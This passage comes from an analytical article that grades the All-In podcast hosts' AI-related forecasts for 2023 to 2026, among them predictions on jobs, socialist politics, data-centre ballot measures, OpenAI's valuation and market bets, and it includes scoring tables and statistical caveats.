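where a is the labour needed per unit and e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If AI halves the labour needed and e is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If e is 0.5, it falls by 29%. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out. Sacks's argument therefore needs an elasticity above 1, and it needs people to remain part of the work. If radiologists no longer had to check the scans, more scans would not create more work for them.

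Sacks and Calacanis could both be right. Demand for experienced programmers might rise while companies hire fewer beginners, which is close to what the payroll records show. For Friedberg's recruiting theory to hold, the new jobs would also have to go to the people whose old jobs are at risk.

### Socialism and the backlash against technology

In January 2025 Friedberg predicted that disruption to jobs and incomes, partly from AI, would strengthen socialist movements. Ten months later Zohran Mamdani, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, won the election for mayor of New York with just over half the vote. Seattle elected Katie Wilson, who also describes herself as a socialist. Socialists clearly gained ground, although more moderate Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey on the same day.

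The prediction was right, but the cause he gave is unproven. Mamdani campaigned on rent, child care and bus fares, and in exit polls more than half of New York's voters named the cost of living as the most important issue. National unemployment was about 4.5%, low by historical standards. Mamdani did win about three-quarters of voters under 30, the age group with the most trouble finding office work, so worries about jobs may have helped. A good test would be whether support for socialists grew fastest in districts with many workers in occupations exposed to AI.

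The hosts returned to the subject in the summer of 2026. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) describes a discussion of how economic frustration was increasing support for socialist policies among traditionally conservative groups. That frustration could come from high rents and grocery bills rather than AI.

The same episode covered a growing backlash against technology leaders and data centres, which Friedberg seems to have predicted in January. He reportedly picked the technology industry as his political loser for 2026. Shortform attributes to him the idea of a referendum against the industry, perhaps around the November midterm elections. Video Highlight lists the prediction without saying who made it, so the attribution to Friedberg is likely but not certain. The recording would show who made it, and All-In's show notes place the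 political losers at 17:45.

Voters in 10 states then held actual referendums on restricting data centres, with 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results were bad for the industry, though these places are not a fair sample of the country, since a measure usually gets onto the ballot where opponents are already organised.

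Friedberg's reasons were about party politics. He thought the left had turned on technology companies for siding with the right, while many on the right still resented them for removing conservatives' posts and accounts. Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, a news organisation that covered the votes. Supporters of either party could make those complaints, and probably would even if technology executives had stayed out of politics. If the pick was his, it is provisionally right, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

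## Did he forecast AI better than the other hosts?

Friedberg forecast AI clearly better than Palihapitiya and about as well as Calacanis. Gavin Baker has the best record, but it comes from a single episode, and Sacks made too few AI picks for a useful comparison.

### The other hosts' picks for 2023 and 2024

Palihapitiya picked Google search as his business loser for 2023. In *E110* he argued that five or six other organisations could crawl the whole web, and that models trained on the same data would give much the same answers. He thought Google might then lose 10% or 15% of its usage. Its search revenue grew by about 8% that year, to $175 billion, and it still handled about nine in ten searches worldwide. The pick was wrong, though Palihapitiya was right that several companies would soon have models about as good as OpenAI's.

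Calacanis picked white-collar workers "with no hard skills". His reason was that companies had hired too many managers, and he pointed to job cuts at Twitter, Amazon and Salesforce, so this was not an AI pick. Friedberg's bet on chip-equipment makers that year was not one either. Sacks made no AI picks for 2023.

Palihapitiya was wrong twice about 2024. He expected the winners to be start-ups that were profitable or had never taken venture capital, because AI would let small teams copy an existing business within months. A few companies fitted that description, such as Midjourney, an image generator with no outside investors. But according to All-In Predictions, venture investors put about $209 billion into American start-ups that year, and AI companies took nearly half of it. He also made the contrarian prediction that OpenAI's value would fall. It slipped from $86 billion to about $80 billion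 in a share sale in February, then reached $157 billion in October.

Calacanis had mixed results that year. He predicted "an amazing turnaround for the entire content industry", and his pick of training-data owners as winners was partly right. Reddit did well from the licensing deals that Friedberg also forecast. *The New York Times*, another of his examples, signed its first AI licence only in May 2025, with Amazon, for an estimated $20 million to $25 million a year. In the same discussion, Calacanis predicted that the newspaper would settle its lawsuit against OpenAI for at least $100 million, which didn't happen.

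His contrarian belief was that Apple would become "a player in AI" by the end of 2024. He was right, because Apple launched a set of AI features that autumn, but the forecast was easy to meet. If he had said "leader", he would have been wrong, because Apple passed harder questions to ChatGPT and later postponed its main upgrade to Siri. He also named efficiency from AI and cheap overseas workers as his trend. Surveys and hiring data support him, although he said start-ups were already using both to become more efficient.

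He chose start-ups that build language models as the worst-performing asset, and said they would all lose 50% to 80% of their value. Cohere's valuation more than doubled and Mistral's roughly tripled. Calacanis had added that the losses wouldn't appear in the companies' books, which makes the claim harder to disprove. Inflection was at least one example of this. Investors had valued it at $4 billion in 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. But the claim was about all such start-ups, so the pick was wrong.

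Sacks picked Anduril, the weapons start-up, for its Roadrunner drone interceptor. He argued that the United States could not keep firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones. In October 2024 the Pentagon ordered more than 500 Roadrunners, along with electronic-warfare equipment, for about $250 million. His pick was right, and his reason was mostly sound. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole sum on interceptors, each would have cost less than $500,000, which is much cheaper than the missile but still hundreds of times the price of the drone.

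Sacks also said that rapid progress in AI would look obvious in five or ten years, and it is too early to tell whether he was right. He probably also bet against the Mag 7 that year, since All-In Predictions lists different picks for worst-performing asset for the other three hosts. The bet was that the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 would do better, but they returned about 16% while the Mag 7 returned 48%. Picks on the Mag 7 count as AI picks here because most of the seven build AI models or the chips that run them.

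### Gavin Baker's year

Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, took the fourth seat in January 2025 while Sacks was preparing to join the Trump administration. He predicted that the best-performing asset would be the makers of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. A year later the hosts said that Micron, one of the three main makers, had gained 230%. Its shares had already jumped in the first days of January 2025, before the recording, so Baker should get credit for a gain nearer 190%.

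It was the best market pick any of the hosts made, and his reason was largely right. Memory makers moved production to high-bandwidth chips to meet demand from AI companies. That left less capacity for ordinary memory, so its price also rose, which added to Micron's profits.

Baker also correctly predicted a shortage of computing power. Within weeks, DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. But Microsoft kept telling investors that it could not meet demand for its cloud services, and OpenAI had to limit image generation in March because its processors were overloaded.

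He was partly right that AI labs would withhold their best models. OpenAI held back the experimental model that earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. But competition pushed the labs to release strong models quickly, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

His pick for business winner can't be scored. According to Video Highlight, he chose businesses that use AI effectively, and any business that did badly could be said not to have used it effectively.

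Baker, Palihapitiya and Friedberg all bet against enterprise software, and all three were right. Palihapitiya also expected the Mag 7 to fall, but the seven stocks rose about 22% on average. Calacanis picked the same stocks as his best-performing asset and was right, because as a group they beat the S&P 500 by about six percentage points, though only Alphabet and Nvidia beat it individually. His picks for business winners, Google and Tesla, were partly right. Alphabet's shares gained about 65%, while Tesla's gained 11% and the company delivered fewer cars than in 2024.

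### Did OpenAI lose its lead?

Calacanis had also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would peak at $157 billion and that the company would lose its lead. In January 2026 he said on the show that he had been right about the lead.

The valuation forecast failed within three months. A funding round announced in March 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and a share sale in October valued it at $500 billion.

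Whether the claim about OpenAI's lead holds depends on the market. Among businesses that buy AI models, OpenAI had probably fallen behind Anthropic by the end of 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that result. But Synopstream, a machine-written summary of the podcast, also describes Anthropic's rise in early 2026 and attributes it to the company's bet on coding.

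The lead in model quality changed hands. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests in November 2025, and OpenAI released a stronger model the following month.

OpenAI was still ahead with the public. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, while Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. The real gap is wider, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. Finance Watcher (2026), a site that summarises investment podcasts, reports that OpenAI missed its 2025 target of a billion weekly users and its revenue target for ChatGPT, but a company can miss its own targets and still be ahead of its competitors.

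Calacanis was therefore right about business customers but wrong about the public and the valuation. The grade is "wrong" because the valuation, as the most specific part of the pick, should count most. A more lenient scorer could fairly choose "partly right".

He had been too pessimistic about OpenAI before. In January 2024 he said that people buying its shares at a $90 billion valuation would be "underwater next year". By the end of 2024 those shares were worth about 70% more, not counting dilution from new shares.

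### The 2026 picks so far

Sacks predicted much better coding assistants. By late 2026 the best models often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his prediction is provisionally right. It was also fairly safe, since the tools had improved quickly in 2025. According to Finance Watcher, Sacks argued in the spring that booming demand for coding might make OpenAI "right for the wrong reason". The company had bought huge amounts of computing power for consumers, whose numbers grew more slowly than planned, and could now use it to serve programmers.

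Calacanis predicted an acquisition above $50 billion, with a company such as Apple, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon buying an AI developer such as xAI or Anthropic. In February SpaceX bought xAI in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. He was right about the size and named the target, but not the buyer. He also had in mind a bold move by a technology giant, whereas this deal was between two companies Elon Musk controlled. For now, the pick counts as partly right.

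He also expected at least two of five named companies to file for a stock-market listing. That forecast is provisionally right, because SpaceX reportedly filed confidentially in April and Anthropic's filing was public by early November.

His pick for business winner, Amazon, is not yet decided. According to Video Highlight, he chose Amazon because he expected it to be the first company with more robots than people contributing to its profits. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had a million robots, up from 750,000 two years earlier, and it employed more than 1.5 million people. At that pace, the robots would outnumber the staff in about 2029.

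Palihapitiya's two AI picks also remain undecided. He expected software companies to suffer because, he said, 90% of their revenue comes from maintaining and moving existing systems, work that AI makes cheaper. Software shares fell sharply early in the year, but his claim was about revenue, and companies will report their full-year accounts in 2027. He also expected large companies to license technology and hire its developers instead of buying whole businesses, since such deals avoid long antitrust reviews. Nvidia had made such a deal with the chip company Groq, reportedly worth $20 billion, about two weeks before the episode. But SpaceX's purchase of xAI was an ordinary takeover, so grading this pick fairly requires counting the year's deals by type.

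### Grades by host

The table covers AI picks from the prediction episodes but leaves out the 2026 forecasts about economic growth and jobs. Each pick earns one point if graded "right" and half a point if graded "partly right". The score is the total points divided by the number of picks graded right, partly right or wrong.

| Host | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Not yet decided | Cannot be scored | Score |
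|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| Sacks | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Friedberg | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 65% |
| Calacanis | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 61% |
| Palihapitiya | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20% |

Friedberg was right about OpenAI, content licensing, the trade between cloud providers and vertical software, American hardware deals, enterprise software and the growth of socialism. He was wrong about vertical SaaS companies and AI news. His 2023 media pick can't be scored. AI was only part of his reasoning for the picks on hardware factories, nuclear power and socialism, and without those three his score drops to 60%.

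Small changes in grading can reverse the order of Friedberg and Calacanis. Software was not literally the worst asset of 2025, so a strict scorer might grade that forecast "partly right", lowering Friedberg's score to 62%. Raising Calacanis's OpenAI pick to "partly right" would lift him to 67%. Palihapitiya would stay behind both even if two of his grades went up a step and two each of Friedberg's and Calacanis's went down a step. He would then have 40%, against 58% for Friedberg and 50% for Calacanis.

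The four-point gap between Friedberg and Calacanis is very weak evidence that one forecasts AI better than the other. If each pick were either a hit or a miss, the standard error of the difference would be about 21 points. A scorer would need roughly 190 picks from each host to distinguish a true success rate of 65% from one of 55%. Friedberg has made 14 AI picks in four years, and at that rate he would need more than 50 years to make 190.

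Luck could also explain much of Baker's score. If five people each make three guesses, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right, there is about a 49% chance that at least one person gets all three right. The size of Micron's gain is better evidence of skill than the number of correct forecasts, but it's only one pick in one year.

### Where the hosts disagreed

The hosts' picks are easier to compare within the same category and year, because they are closer in difficulty. Friedberg's best result came in the worst-asset category for 2024. His bet against vertical software made money when paired with a bet on the cloud providers, while Calacanis's bet against AI start-ups and Sacks's probable bet against the Mag 7 both failed.

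He did worst in the business-winner category that year. He seems to have picked commodity businesses, since the other three hosts have different picks. Energy and materials companies lagged far behind the market, and Sacks's pick of Anduril and Calacanis's of data owners were both better. For 2025, Friedberg and Calacanis each earned "partly right" in this category, but Alphabet was a much bigger winner than any robot maker.

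The 2025 bets against software can't show who understood AI best, because three of the four participants made them. Calacanis appears to have bet against traditional car makers and property instead, which counts against him. General Motors' shares rose by about half that year.

Friedberg took a risk as the only host to name OpenAI as a winner for 2023, and he was right. In the same episode, Palihapitiya explained why he preferred to bet on Google's decline. Over the next two years, he and Calacanis both wrongly predicted that OpenAI's value would fall or stop rising. These OpenAI predictions are the best evidence that Friedberg judged AI better than they did, though they concern only one company. Of the other picks he made alone, he was wrong about vertical SaaS in 2024 and only partly right about robots and, so far, Huawei.

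### Market picks and a simple rule

Some AI picks have a market price, so the size of the gain or loss can be measured. The figures below cover calendar years, except Baker's, which starts from the recording. Friedberg's 2024 trade has a range because the result depends on how much of each cloud provider an investor held. Equal holdings give 17.7 points. Holdings in proportion to the companies' sizes give 14.7, since All-In Predictions puts the three providers' combined gain at about 29%.

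| Year | Host | Bet | Result against the benchmark, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Friedberg | Cloud providers over vertical software | +14.7 to +17.7 |
| 2024 | Sacks (probably) | The other 493 S&P 500 companies over the Mag 7 | −32 |
| 2025 | Baker | Memory makers, measured by Micron | about +170 |
| 2025 | Friedberg, Baker, Palihapitiya | Against enterprise software | +10 |
| 2025 | Calacanis | The Mag 7 | +6 |
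| 2025 | Palihapitiya | Against the Mag 7 | −6 |

Friedberg made money on both of his bets, though both were against software.

He looks worse when the comparison includes every pick for best-performing asset, including those unrelated to AI. A simple alternative is to hold the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, every year. It rose by about 54% in 2023, 25% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

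In 2023 that rule would have beaten all three picks with a measurable return. Palihapitiya and Sacks chose cash and short-term government debt, which paid about 5%. The nine companies Friedberg named gained about 16% on average, and only the two chip-equipment makers beat the Nasdaq 100. Calacanis chose investments in very young start-ups, which have no market price.

The rule would have won again in 2024, beating all four hosts. Palihapitiya came closest with public software shares, which gained about 23%. Calacanis's basket of DoorDash, Airbnb and Uber gained about 21%, and Sacks's energy stocks returned less than 6%. Friedberg apparently chose a uranium fund, which lost about 0.5%.

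The hosts' picks did better in 2025. Baker's pick, memory makers, beat the Nasdaq 100 easily, while Calacanis's Mag 7 and Friedberg's Chinese technology stocks beat it by two or three percentage points. The hosts mentioned Alibaba's 85% gain when they looked back, but Friedberg had picked the whole sector, which rose much less. Palihapitiya chose credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against borrowers failing to pay, and these have no single return to compare.

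The Nasdaq 100 beat seven of the ten picks that can be compared. An investor who started with $100 and moved it into Friedberg's new pick each January would have had about $142 at the end of 2025. The same $100 in the Nasdaq 100 would have grown to about $231.

Choosing that index now involves some hindsight, because it fell by about a third in 2022 and few people expected it to recover so strongly. But the S&P 500 was an obvious choice in January 2023, and it would have turned the $100 into about $178.
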